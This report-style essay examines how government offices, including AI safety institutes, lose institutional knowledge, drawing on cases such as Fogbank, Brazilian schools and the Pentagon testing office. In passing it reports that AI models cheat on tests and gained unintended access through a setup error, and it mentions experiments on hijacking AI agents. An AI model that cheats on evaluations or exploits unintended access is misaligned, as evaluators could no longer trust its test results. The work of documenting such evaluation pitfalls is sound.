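### Can documents replace the people who wrote them?

Nuclear weapons programs are a hard test of whether knowledge leaves with staff, because governments have strong reasons to preserve it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of these programs and designers' recollections that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If all design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and anyone who resumed the work would partly have to reinvent them.

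Staff at an AI office have some tacit knowledge that they could easily write down but haven't, such as why they dropped a test, and some that they may be unable to write down, such as how they recognize a model that is doing worse than it should. The office has to deal with these two kinds differently.

Experts can badly underestimate how much of this knowledge a job requires. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously. Wigner made this mistake even though he understood the theory as well as anyone. A senior official who has read an institute's reports could similarly underestimate how hard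 it would be for a new team to produce the next one.

MacKenzie and Spinardi relied partly on designers, who have reason to stress how much depends on them. Fogbank, a classified material in some American warheads, is a useful case because the government actually tried to start making it again. It had closed the plant that made Fogbank, and in 2000 it decided to resume production to refurbish an old warhead. By then, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, had lost virtually all its knowledge of how to make the material. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, NNSA said that many of the experienced staff had retired. GAO found that the agency had also kept few records of the process.

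The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that engineers developed a tentative method in March 2007, but the final tests showed problems with the material. NNSA made the work a top priority that September, and that effort failed too. A year and $69 million later, the agency found a method that worked. The Navy received its first refurbished warhead nearly a decade after the program began.

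Retirements only partly explain the trouble with Fogbank. According to Historic Mysteries, the original material contained an important impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed before anyone realized that it mattered. A popular history website is weak evidence about a classified process, but Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which discusses an article in a Los Alamos journal, also singles out the impurity. The original makers had not known about its role either, so NNSA could not have learned it by calling them all back or from a perfect record of what they knew. A detailed record of their ingredients and methods might still have led the engineers to the answer sooner.

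Fogbank supports MacKenzie and Spinardi only in part. It confirms that an organization can make something without having the knowledge on paper. But no one on the staff had the missing knowledge either, so keeping them might not have been enough once the cleaning methods changed. The loss was also temporary. NNSA said that the new material was as good as the original, if not better, and the engineers could control its quality more closely because they now knew what the impurity did.

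Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns on nuclear weapons, objects to how advocates of new warheads have used the Fogbank story. They cited the lost material and the shrinking workforce as reasons the old designs could not last. The group says the government only had to give some priority to making Fogbank again. That understates how long it took, but the warning also applies to AI offices. An official who wants a bigger budget, or a contractor who wants to build a new testing system, benefits if people believe the old knowledge is gone for good.

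AI tests can also depend on something that nobody has noticed. If the UK institute's staff had missed the setup error that gave models extra access in the Zero Energy tests, a later team that set up the same range correctly might have seen scores fall and concluded that the newer models were worse at hacking. The original staff could not have corrected them, because they would not have known about the error either.

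## Does the loss make government perform worse?

The US government spent at least $69 million relearning how to make Fogbank, but the departure of experienced staff was only part of the reason. Most evidence that memory loss harms government also has other possible explanations. Agencies that lose many people are often in trouble already, with a hostile minister, a shrinking budget or a failed project, and any of these could make their work worse even if no knowledge were lost. To tell whether losing staff caused the poor performance, researchers need to study agencies that lost staff for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing.

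### Close elections in Brazil

Mayoral elections in Brazil come close to providing this. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares municipalities where the ruling party narrowly lost with those where it narrowly won. The two groups are probably much alike, so a gap between them soon after the election most likely comes from the change of party. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in the results at the point where the winner changes.

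Brazilian mayors have a lot of control over schools. Municipalities run 68 percent of primary schools, and politicians appoint about 60 percent of the headmasters in them. About a third of the teachers work on contracts without job security, and the municipality can transfer the rest. In the working-paper version, Akhtari and colleagues (2018) examined the elections of 2008 and 2012. A year after a new party took over, the replacement rate was 28 percentage points higher for headmasters and 11 points higher for teachers than in municipalities where the old party had stayed.

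Test scores also fell, by roughly 0.08 standard deviations for fourth graders and 0.05 for eighth graders, according to the American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022). A drop of 0.08 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile nationally to about the 47th. That is small for one child, but it affected whole towns and is about a third the size of the gains from some of the most successful education reforms.

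Other explanations fit the results poorly. In the same towns, schools that the mayor did not run had no unusual turnover and no drop in scores, which rules out a local recession or crime wave. Education spending did not fall. The effect was similar whether the new party was to the left or the right of the old one. In *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, Gallegos (2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences.

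This is good evidence that replacing staff for political reasons can harm a public service. It is weaker evidence about memory, because the new headmasters also had less experience of the job and the new teachers had less education. Akhtari and colleagues calculated that these differences could not account for the whole drop. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training, fewer programs for students and less cooperation. Those problems could arise because the people who knew how the school worked had gone, or because the new staff did not know each other yet.

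Leaver, Lemos and Scur, in *Understanding school management with public data*, addressed memory a little more directly. They used questionnaires from a national survey to score how well each school was managed, and found that management got worse after a ruling party's narrow defeat. But in schools that kept their principal, they found no drop in either management or test scores. They concluded that new principals had failed to keep up their predecessors' better practices, failed to make improvements of their own, or both. Only a failure to keep up earlier practices would be a loss of institutional memory. The finding about schools that kept their principal is also less reliable than the first, because new mayors may have chosen to keep the principals of the best-run schools.

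Some of the disruption may start before the new party takes office. Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, argues that politicians who lose an election also reshuffle the bureaucracy before they leave. The person a newcomer most needs to consult may therefore have been moved weeks before she arrives.

The Brazilian results suggest that a change of government does most harm where the winning party can replace the people doing the work. The UK institute in July 2024 was more like the schools that mayors did not control, because the party in power changed but the technical staff largely stayed. The US institute in early 2025 was more exposed, because NIST could easily dismiss the institute's recent hires. But an AI office's work changes more from year to year than a school's, so we can infer little about either institute from the size of the effect in Brazil.

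### Vacant posts in US agencies

American researchers have mostly studied agency leaders. *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2022) used a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated, from 1 to 5, how well their own agencies carried out their missions. For 77 agencies, the study compared each agency's average rating with the number of months it had gone without a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office in 2017.

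Each year without a confirmed head was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower. Agencies that had lacked one for three or four years scored about one standard deviation below those that had always had one. The number of leadership changes had no clear effect. Vacancy and turnover can differ, as two cases from Trump's first term show. The Department of Veterans Affairs had four secretaries, counting acting ones, but lacked a confirmed one for only about four months. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had the same leader throughout, but the Senate never confirmed anyone to the post.

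If agencies suffered mainly because departing leaders took their knowledge with them, frequent leadership changes should have done more damage than long vacancies. Many acting leaders are also career officials who know the agency better than any appointee would. Piper and Lewis instead explain the damage by noting that acting leaders expect to leave soon and avoid problems that take years to fix, staff become demoralized, and outsiders put off committing to anything until someone permanent arrives.

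A later study, *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025), gives the example of Kathleen McGettigan, who ran the Office of Personnel Management for the first half of 2021. The agency had a backlog of retirement claims, which its staff processed by hand. McGettigan had worked there for years and had plenty of institutional memory, but automating the system would have taken much longer than the few months she expected to be in charge.

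The 2022 study has serious limits. Only 9.1 percent of the executives completed the survey, and they were judging their own agencies. The study also captures only one moment, so agencies may have had trouble attracting leaders because they were weak, rather than becoming weak because they lacked leaders. Piper and Lewis tried to allow for this by controlling for other officials' 2014 ratings of how skilled each agency's workforce was.

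To avoid relying on self-ratings, Richardson and colleagues asked executives to rate other agencies they worked with. Across 125 agencies, a year's vacancy was associated with a score 0.14 to 0.17 lower, on a scale from about −2 to 1.4. The difference grew early in a vacancy and levelled off after about three years, perhaps because people got used to the acting leader. The pattern was slightly stronger when nine agencies on which Republican and Democratic executives clearly disagreed were left out.

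In the same study, each change of leader was associated with a slightly higher score, by about 0.1. This counts against the view that every departure at the top does lasting harm. But it doesn't show that losing a director helps an agency, since a president may replace leaders sooner at agencies he cares about.

The head of the US center does not need Senate confirmation, so neither study covers the post, but the reasons vacancies hurt could still apply. From July until at least November 2026 the center had only an acting director, who was also running NIST, and companies had reason to wait before agreeing to anything new. The vacancy may have done more harm than losing what Chris Fall had learned in three months.

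### What does a reorganization cost?

Research on merging and moving offices mostly measures financial cost. The most ambitious attempt is *Reorganising central government* (2010), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. The office found more than 90 reorganizations between May 2005 and June 2009 and surveyed the 51 most significant. It put their total cost at £780 million, or about £15 million each. The organizations had reported only £550 million. The auditors estimated the rest because many organizations had listed activities that clearly cost money without giving a figure.

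They gave seven reasons why even the higher total was too low. One was that it left out the loss of "expertise, institutional memory and strategic focus", which they considered a real cost but hard to quantify. It also left out the poor early performance of new organizations, although a third of those surveyed reported a temporary drop in productivity and three-fifths a drop in morale.

The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* does include an estimate for lost productivity. It puts the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, with up to £34 million on top while staff adjust. Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, explains where the second figure comes from. The think tank assumed that a fifth of the staff would be 20 percent less productive for ten months:

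0.20 × 0.20 × 10/12 ≈ 0.033

The estimated productivity loss is about 3.3 percent of a year's staff costs, or £34 million for the large business department that the government created in 2016. Johnstone's article treats £34 million as the total in places, which would make the productivity loss only £19 million. The think tank called its assumption conservative but did not measure anyone's output.

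By the same formula, an office with the US institute's basic $10 million budget would lose no more than about $330,000, even if it spent every dollar on salaries. In an office that small, the harm from losing the only person who understands a test has little to do with the size of the payroll. The Institute for Government has acknowledged that its estimates leave out lost institutional memory, according to Civil Service World's *Beef up select committees to prevent "disruptive" Whitehall rejigs*.

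Britain merged its foreign and international development ministries in 2020. The National Audit Office's *Progress with the merger of FCO and DFID* (2024) gives a minimum cost of £24.7 million, which again excludes the cost of lower productivity.

| Estimate | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, 2010: £780 million for 51 reorganizations | Mainly staff, computer systems, property and corporate functions | 42 mostly smaller reorganizations, many costs to other bodies, slow starts, lost memory |
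| Institute for Government, 2019: £15 million or more for a new department, plus up to £34 million | Setting up offices and systems, and an assumed drop in productivity | Lost memory |
| National Audit Office, 2024: at least £24.7 million for one merger | Direct costs over three years, such as staff, consultants and computer systems | Lower productivity from disruption |

Some evidence also suggests that the department lost expertise after the merger. Dunton (2025), looking back on 20 years of British reorganizations, reports that annual turnover among senior civil servants rose from 7.6 percent before the merger to 11.7 percent in 2022–23, and almost doubled in the grade below, to 10.4 percent. According to Civil Service World, the number of expert development adviser roles fell by 14 percent between 2019 and 2022, and the new department rated the risk to its development skills as "severe".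 Britain cut its aid budget in the same period, so the merger was probably not the only cause. Dunton adds that computer problems hampered the department's response to the fall of Kabul and the invasion of Ukraine, though these problems came from the reorganization itself rather than from lost institutional memory.

Some reorganizations do more good than harm. The Institute for Government accepts that they can force neglected issues onto the agenda and shake up departments that perform badly. It thinks the Department for Work and Pensions, created in 2001, has lasted well, partly because officials first tested the arrangement around the country. When a later government abolished or merged 262 public bodies, the National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government bodies* put the transition costs at £830 million or more, nearly twice the departments' estimate. It also projected savings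 of £800 million to £900 million a year.

It is usually impossible to tell whether services got better or worse after a reorganization. None of the departments surveyed in 2010 had set measures for the benefits they expected, and the National Audit Office's *Reorganising government* says that departments still generally do not track costs or benefits. The cost estimates therefore cannot settle whether memory loss harms government, but they do show that officials could reorganize an AI office and report a modest bill that leaves out the loss of institutional memory.

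### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members on the likely effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. A new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995, when OTA had 143 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created it, so the office still legally exists.

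OTA left better records than most closed offices. It published about 750 reports, and the full collection came out on CD-ROM after the closure. Princeton University still keeps it online. Some of the reports are still useful. In 1983 OTA reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees, and people studying the subject can still learn from how it weighed the evidence. OTA's forecasts about the computers of the 1990s are now mainly of interest to historians.

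The reports preserved much less about how the staff worked. For each large study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups, sent drafts to reviewers who disagreed with one another, and set out several policy options without recommending one. A reader can see who was on the panel, but not how the staff got opponents to accept the result as fair or persuaded a congressional committee to ask a more useful question.

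Those who wanted to revive OTA had to rebuild most of this. GAO did a trial technology assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. In January 2019 it set up a science and technology team of about 50 people and planned to more than double it. That December, 24 years after OTA closed, it issued a draft handbook on how to design a technology assessment. The same year, House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart OTA, but the final budget did not include the money. A study that Congress had requested from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead.

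It is hard to say how much Congress suffered after OTA closed, because nobody can observe the laws Congress would have passed with OTA's help. Supporters of the closure argued that members could get advice from universities, the National Academies and other parts of Congress. The closure also removed OTA's staff and budget along with its memory, and without staff it could not have produced new reports even if its memory had survived intact. The case does show that a nearly complete set of publications was not enough to restart the work.

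### The pandemic playbook

OTA wrote its reports for Congress and the public. The White House pandemic playbook was closer to a handover document, because outgoing officials wrote it for whoever had to manage the next outbreak. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, President Obama's National Security Council staff produced a 69-page guide to the decisions that a dangerous new disease would require. It listed questions to ask at each stage, such as whether health workers had enough protective equipment, and the agencies that should answer them.

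Besides leaving a document, the outgoing Obama staff ran an exercise for incoming Trump officials in January 2017 that included a pandemic. Politico reported in March 2020 that about two-thirds of the Trump officials who took part had since left the administration. In 2018 the National Security Council had also folded its separate pandemic unit into other teams, and the unit's head had left.

Politico published the playbook that same month, when COVID-19 was already spreading across the United States. Former officials said the administration had heard about it in 2017 but never adopted it as policy. A National Security Council official confirmed the staff knew of it, but called it dated and said newer plans had replaced it. The administration had published a biodefense strategy in 2018 and run a large exercise on pandemic flu in 2019. In May 2020 the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell,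 said Obama's team had left no plan, but corrected himself a few days later.

This fits Pollitt's description of available records that nobody thinks to use or wants to use, but it also fits the administration's explanation that it had something better. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a new team has a motive to call its predecessor's work outdated, whether or not the team has read it.

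The playbook is evidence that a careful written handover can go unused within four years, but it does not show how much harm the neglect caused or whether using it would have saved lives. Officials could have followed its advice to check the supply of masks, but they would still have had to find any that were missing. Good preparation on paper was also a poor guide to what happened next, since an international index of health security had ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in 2019.

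### The case for forgetting

Stark studies the harm that institutional amnesia does, but he also thinks governments can remember too much. Old habits last because people remember them. Staff who still know and prefer an old method may adopt only half of a new one and end up with something worse than either. Stark draws on management research on "unlearning", in which an organization deliberately drops routines that no longer work.

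He sees other benefits too. When an official changes jobs, her old office loses what she knew, but her new one gains it, and the government may coordinate better. After a public failure, a restructuring can let staff stop defending the past. In the talk that Cosstick reported, Dennis Grube similarly said that memories "can constrain, as well as enable" and that some creative forgetting may help governments innovate.

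This could apply to an AI institute. Its founders chose their methods in a hurry in 2023 and 2024. When a benchmark stops being useful, a tester who spent a year building it may be slower to drop it than a newcomer from industry with no attachment to it.

But unlearning requires someone to decide what to discard. When an office lays off recent hires or loses staff to a competitor that pays more, it loses good and bad knowledge alike. Staff also have to remember a bad idea to avoid it. Stark himself warns that governments forget which ideas failed and then bring them back as innovations. The UK institute replaced its early hacking puzzles with simulated networks because its staff had used the puzzles and knew what was wrong with them.

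The more moderate claim is that some turnover is good for an office and a lot is bad. Stark cites a 1984 paper by Abelson and Baysinger, who proposed that as turnover increases, performance first rises because new people bring ideas and weak performers leave, then falls as turnover does more harm. The studies above fit this claim, since wholesale replacement hurt Brazilian schools while a change of leader did US agencies no obvious harm. But many other results would fit it too, unless someone can say where performance peaks. Stark doesn't think anyone can say this in general, because the peak depends on the office and nobody can quantify memory.

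### Does old knowledge about AI still matter?

A stronger argument, specific to AI offices, is that much of what they know soon becomes worthless. By December 2026 the newest models were completing every run on a simulated network much harder than the one the UK institute had used that spring. Officials can learn almost nothing about what today's models can do from a 2024 model's scores, so an office that lost only its old scores would not lose much.

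A test's design stays useful longer than its scores. The US institute's design for its January 2025 experiments on hijacking AI agents was still in use 18 months later, with new attacks and new models. Old scores still have some use, because the center needed its earlier data to put a new Chinese model on the same scale as previous ones.

Knowledge of past mistakes probably stays useful longest. Testers have learned that models cheat, that a setup error can give a model access it should not have, and that raising the limit on computing power can change how fast progress appears to be. These problems can return with every new model. A team that has never encountered them may publish a false result before it learns of them.

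Rapid change therefore weakens the case for keeping every result, but not for keeping experienced testers. It also leaves less time to recover lost expertise. A ministry that forgets how to plan for floods may have several years before the next one, but an AI institute that needs six months to relearn how to run a test may miss the release of the models it was supposed to examine.

### Do experts still serve the public after they leave?

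Experts who leave a government office usually keep working on the same subject. Elizabeth Kelly went to Anthropic, where staff can change a model before the public uses it. Some, like the Pentagon's former technology chief for AI, go to laboratories that work for the government. Others join nonprofits that test models or governments that share their results with allies. The public may be no worse off if a good tester moves from an institute to one of these places, and could be better off if she has more computing power and fewer obstacles there.

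Stark would count such people as external memory, which helps a government only as long as officials can reach them. A former colleague at a federally funded laboratory or an allied institute can usually take a call. Someone at an AI company may be just as willing, but she has agreed to keep her employer's secrets and has a financial interest in its success. She can make her own company's models safer, but she can't give the government an independent opinion of them and is poorly placed to advise on regulating a competitor.

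A departure can thus help AI safety while hurting the office. Which effect is larger depends on the person and the job she takes, and there seem to be no data on either institute's former staff with which to compare the gains and losses.

### Has anyone measured the harm in an AI office?

No published study seems to have measured how much harm memory loss has done in a government AI office. Research on other parts of government has not got much further. Grube said in 2021 that researchers "don't really know what happens when institutional memory changes in government", and was starting a project to find out.

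AI offices are particularly hard to study because they are few and young, and much of their work is confidential. Outsiders have no turnover figures from either institute and no recent model assessments from the US center, so they cannot compare the loss of staff with the quality of the work.

The closest thing to a measured effect comes from Advana, the Pentagon's data platform, where upgrades fell behind after key architects and their staff left in 2025. But Advana lost both their knowledge and their labor, and the reported delays do not show how much each loss contributed. To find out, researchers would need to compare teams of similar size and skill, some with experienced members and some without. They could ask each team to reproduce an old test, then record how long the team took and how many known mistakes it repeated.

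## How could the knowledge be preserved?

Congress has never written the US institute into law, so the administration can rename it, replace its leaders or stop its reports without a vote. Several members of Congress want to write it into law. Managers can also take easier steps on their own, such as recording why a test failed or introducing a departing tester's successor to the right people.

### Writing the US institute into law

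A legal mandate mainly protects an office from being closed or losing its duties to another agency. At least four proposals from 2026 would give the US institute such a mandate. In February, Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* in the Senate. In April, Ted Lieu introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) in the House. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Two weeks later, Obernolte introduced a much shorter bill in the House about the institute alone, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).

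The figure below for Lieu's bill comes from ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) and the one for the June draft from FedScoop.

| Proposal | Money for the institute | Terms that affect its memory | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Cantwell's bill | No amount in the section that creates the center | Doubles NIST's quota of specially paid experts to 30; sets up a consortium of outside experts | Sent to committee, February |
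| Lieu's bill | $10 million | Puts the center in law within NIST | Sent to committee, April |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | The center certifies private auditors of AI companies | Draft, June |
| Obernolte's short bill | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Up to 15 specially paid experts; staff exchanges with friendly foreign institutes; ends after five years | Approved by committee, June 25 |

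None of these is law. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on Obernolte's short bill since the House Science Committee approved it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Young and Cantwell have already done so once, because the version of their bill that a Senate committee approved in 2024 never became law.

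Obernolte's short bill has the most support so far, and some of its terms would help. The center's director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council and OSTP, so testers could reach decision-makers without moving to the White House. The Commerce Department would also have to tell Congress every year about the center's staffing gaps, which outsiders currently have to guess at.

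The bill leaves a lot unprotected, though. The director "may" publish an assessment but does not have to, so the White House could still stop the reports. The bill sets no minimum number of staff, and although it authorizes money, Congress decides each year how much to provide. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own figure of $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 specially paid experts.

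The institute would also get its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In the June text, the entry for the law's table of contents still has "Standards" instead of "Security", so the law would contain two names for the same office unless someone corrects it.

Young and Cantwell's bill has a different weakness. It would let only the center and the company itself see a company's confidential material. Other agencies and the public would get only summaries with identifying details removed. Companies may share more on those terms, but no other agency could keep a second copy of the material or learn to interpret it. If the center lost the few people who understood a company's results, the only experts left would work for that company.

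### The weapons testers Congress tried to protect

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office shows how far a law can protect an office's staff. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or combat. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create it. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, no major weapon can go into full production without the office's approval. None of the bills would give the US institute anything like that power.

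On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. In his memo, he called much of its work redundant and promised to save more than $300 million a year from an office that had been costing about $377 million. The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit Congress requested.

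The cuts damaged several kinds of memory. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more weapons programs, sometimes in fields they did not know. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) mentions a particular gap in electronic warfare. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, but the cuts did not cause the whole drop, because some of the programs no longer overseen had finished testing, merged or ended.

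The office also lost its backup, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research center that had long provided analysts and maintained the raw test data. When Hegseth ended the contract, staff lost access to the data for about two months. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which quotes the audit at length, this was hardest on people trying to cover for colleagues who had just left. IDA's president told his staff that IDA could not keep its workforce at the same size without the contract's funding, and that the loss affected the whole organization. IDA also runs the institute that does analysis for the White House science office, so a Pentagon cut could also weaken the knowledge IDA holds for that office.

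The auditors relied heavily on interviews with people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and the letter comes from lawmakers who want the cuts reversed. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded faults, but it did not find a case where that had happened.

Because of the law, the office still exists with the same legal duties, and Congress had grounds to demand explanations. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to request enough money for the office and for outside research centers to support it. But the Pentagon missed a 60-day deadline to report on the effects of the cuts and still had not sent the report by May 2026.

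A law that creates an office protects its existence much better than it protects its staff, but Congress could write a more specific law. GAO asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts, and whether the Pentagon should build its own store of test data instead of relying on IDA's. An equivalent law for the US institute could require a senior career deputy, a government copy of all test data, and publication of every assessment unless the director gives Congress a reason for withholding it. The Pentagon's record suggests that an administration might still miss the deadlines, but Congress would find out sooner.

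### Deputies and career posts

The weapons office used to have deputy directors from the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials. According to GAO, they kept the office's work going when administrations and directors changed. Their rank, roughly equal to a two-star general's, helped when they had to tell the Army or Navy that a weapon did not work. Hegseth's reorganization eliminated these posts. Ordinary program staff also served as deputies after that, without authority to supervise others. The current director told GAO that he is trying to make the deputies supervisors again, at a lower rank than before.

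A career deputy protects against the loss of a director, the most frequent disruption at the US institute. The deputy would need to know what each company has agreed to, which findings went to whom, and why the office chose its methods, but would not need to be the office's best tester. This would have been useful in 2026, when three people ran the institute between April and July. The evidence comes mostly from testimony in GAO's audit, and also from the Brazilian schools that kept their principals and did not get worse. The arrangement fails when a minister abolishes the post, and it creates a new risk if the deputy becomes the only person who knows these things.

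An office can pair short-term technical experts, who know the latest models, with career evaluators who stay long enough to remember the last three generations of tests. Young and Cantwell's bill would push agencies toward this arrangement. Contractors, fellows and anyone else working on its programs who is not a federal employee would have to certify that they will not carry out functions that only the government should perform. Inspectors general would check each year who pays these people and what they do. An outside expert could still run a test, but a federal employee would have to decide what the government does about the result, so at least one employee would need to understand the result.

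The pairing stops working if the career employee's technical skills go out of date. An evaluator who spends five years managing agreements may no longer be able to tell a good test from a bad one. She needs time to run tests herself, but managers under pressure tend to cut that time first.

### Staggered terms

Many experts will take a government job for only a few years, but an office can at least stagger their terms. Suppose an institute has 12 testers on three-year terms. If they all start in the same month, they could all leave together three years later. If the institute hires one every three months instead, one leaves each quarter, and at that point the other 11 have between 3 and 33 months of experience.

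Staggered hiring also reduces the damage from a cut aimed at recent hires. An office that hired all 12 testers at once could lose all of them to such a cut during their first year, while an office that staggered hiring would have only about four testers in their first year at any time.

Congress uses staggered terms for bodies such as the Federal Reserve's board, largely to stop one president from replacing everyone. There seems to be no study of whether staggered terms preserve technical knowledge in a testing office. They cost almost nothing to set up, but people can still leave before their terms end, and the system depends on steady hiring. A one-year hiring freeze would leave this office with eight testers instead of 12.

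### Overlap between leavers and successors

Overlap means that a successor starts before their predecessor leaves. This helps preserve tacit knowledge, because the two can work on the same test and the successor can ask about things that neither would have thought to write down.

The best evidence that a structured handover helps comes from hospitals. Starmer and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014 on nine hospitals where trainee doctors adopted a standard way of handing over patients at the end of a shift. Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm to patients by 30 percent, and the handovers took no longer than before. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. A tester also has to pass on years of experience, which is much harder than describing a patient's condition. But the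 practice of having the recipient repeat the information back should transfer well, because it lets both people notice misunderstandings.

A month of overlap between a departing evaluator and a successor costs a month of extra salary. For an evaluator who costs $240,000 a year, that is $20,000, or 0.2 percent of the US institute's basic budget. Timing is harder, since government hiring often takes months and most people give a few weeks' notice. An office can avoid this problem by naming a second person to learn each test long before anyone resigns.

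Overlap between departing staff and their successors doesn't help when an agency dismisses people suddenly. But if staff take deferred resignation, the agency could ask them to spend the first two weeks of their paid leave on handovers.

### Ways back for former staff

The government can recover some knowledge by rehiring the person who has it. Many former career employees can return to federal service without competing against the public. An agency can also hire someone as a part-time consultant for up to 130 days a year. Federal ethics law limits how former officials may represent a new employer on matters they handled in government, but an exception for scientific and technical information generally allows a former tester to explain how an old test worked.

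Jade Leung's role as vice-chair of the UK institute also gives her former colleagues a recognized way to ask for her advice. Obernolte's short bill would let the US institute exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries. A tester who spent a year in London, for example, would come back with contacts and methods her colleagues lack.

Bringing back former staff works after a staff cut and even after a closure, when few other measures do. It is least useful when the person has joined an AI company. Returning staff may also be out of date, and they have to want to come back, which is less likely after what happened to Collin Burns.

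### Logs that give reasons

A decision log is a running list of choices and the reasons for them. Software engineers often keep one with their code, so that anyone who wonders about a setting can find the explanation there. A useful entry for an AI institute would take about ten minutes to write and would give the date, the decision, the rejected options, the reason, the people who took part, and the kind of evidence that should make a successor reconsider.

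Logging when to reconsider a decision matters because AI changes quickly. If staff log that they allowed each model only 50 attempts because they could not afford more, a successor can raise the limit when computing power gets cheaper. Without that explanation, she may keep it at 50 for years.

A log of abandoned tests is shorter and possibly more valuable. It records what went wrong with each test and how the staff found out, so a successor can check new tests for the same faults.

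Logs cost little but often go unread. NASA has kept a database of lessons from its projects since the 1990s, but its inspector general found in 2012 that project managers rarely consulted it or added to it. Melling's archive at the UK health department was also little used. A manager can reduce this risk by making the log part of the work, for example by requiring staff to check the failed-test log before approving a new test and say which entries apply.

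Officials may also write less frankly if they expect Congress or a future administration to read the log. But they can usually record the technical reasons safely, and testers need those most.

### What the UK institute's software stores

The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 and lets anyone use and modify it. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks and the right answers, if there are any. The solver is the procedure the model goes through, including its instructions and any tools it can use. The scorer checks whether the model succeeded. To test a new model, staff can change the model name in the settings and run the same evaluation.

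Every run leaves a log of the model's name, settings, messages, tool calls, scores, any errors and the code version. A newcomer can read what the model did in a run from 2024 and apply a new scorer to the log without running the model again. This partly solves the problem of companies withdrawing old models, since a tester who finds a scoring mistake in 2026 can correct the results for a model that is no longer available.

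| Inspect can store | Inspect cannot store |
|---|---|
| The tasks and answers | Whether the answers have leaked into a company's training data |
| The instructions and tools a model received | Better instructions that the staff never tried |
| A full transcript of each run | The experience to recognize that a model gave up too early |
| The settings | The reason for a setting, unless someone adds a note |
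| The name of the model | Permission to use it |

The strongest evidence that Inspect preserves knowledge may be its wide use outside the institute. The US institute's staff adapted an academic test of agent hijacking to run on it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, switched from its own software to Inspect. Outside contributors have written Inspect versions of well over a hundred public tests. If the UK institute lost its whole team, other people could still run its software and teach newcomers to use it. By comparison, only Pentagon staff and contractors could maintain Advana, and upgrades stalled when some of them left.

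Even though Inspect is widely used, somebody has to keep it working as companies change how their models connect to other programs. Tests also become less useful once they are public, because a company may train its models on the answers, deliberately or not. Institutes therefore publish the software but keep their most important tests private, and those tests could be lost if an institute closed.

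### Who outside the office could hold it?

Other governments are the most natural choice for preserving the knowledge. The international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 has ten members, including Japan, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. Members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models and compare their test setups. Participants learn about each other's methods, so an institute that loses its testers could ask the others for help.

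The network was also renamed in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Its members can share methods easily, but secrecy laws and agreements with companies restrict what they can say about particular models. American budget cuts would not close a foreign institute, but an American administration could stop its own staff from talking to one.

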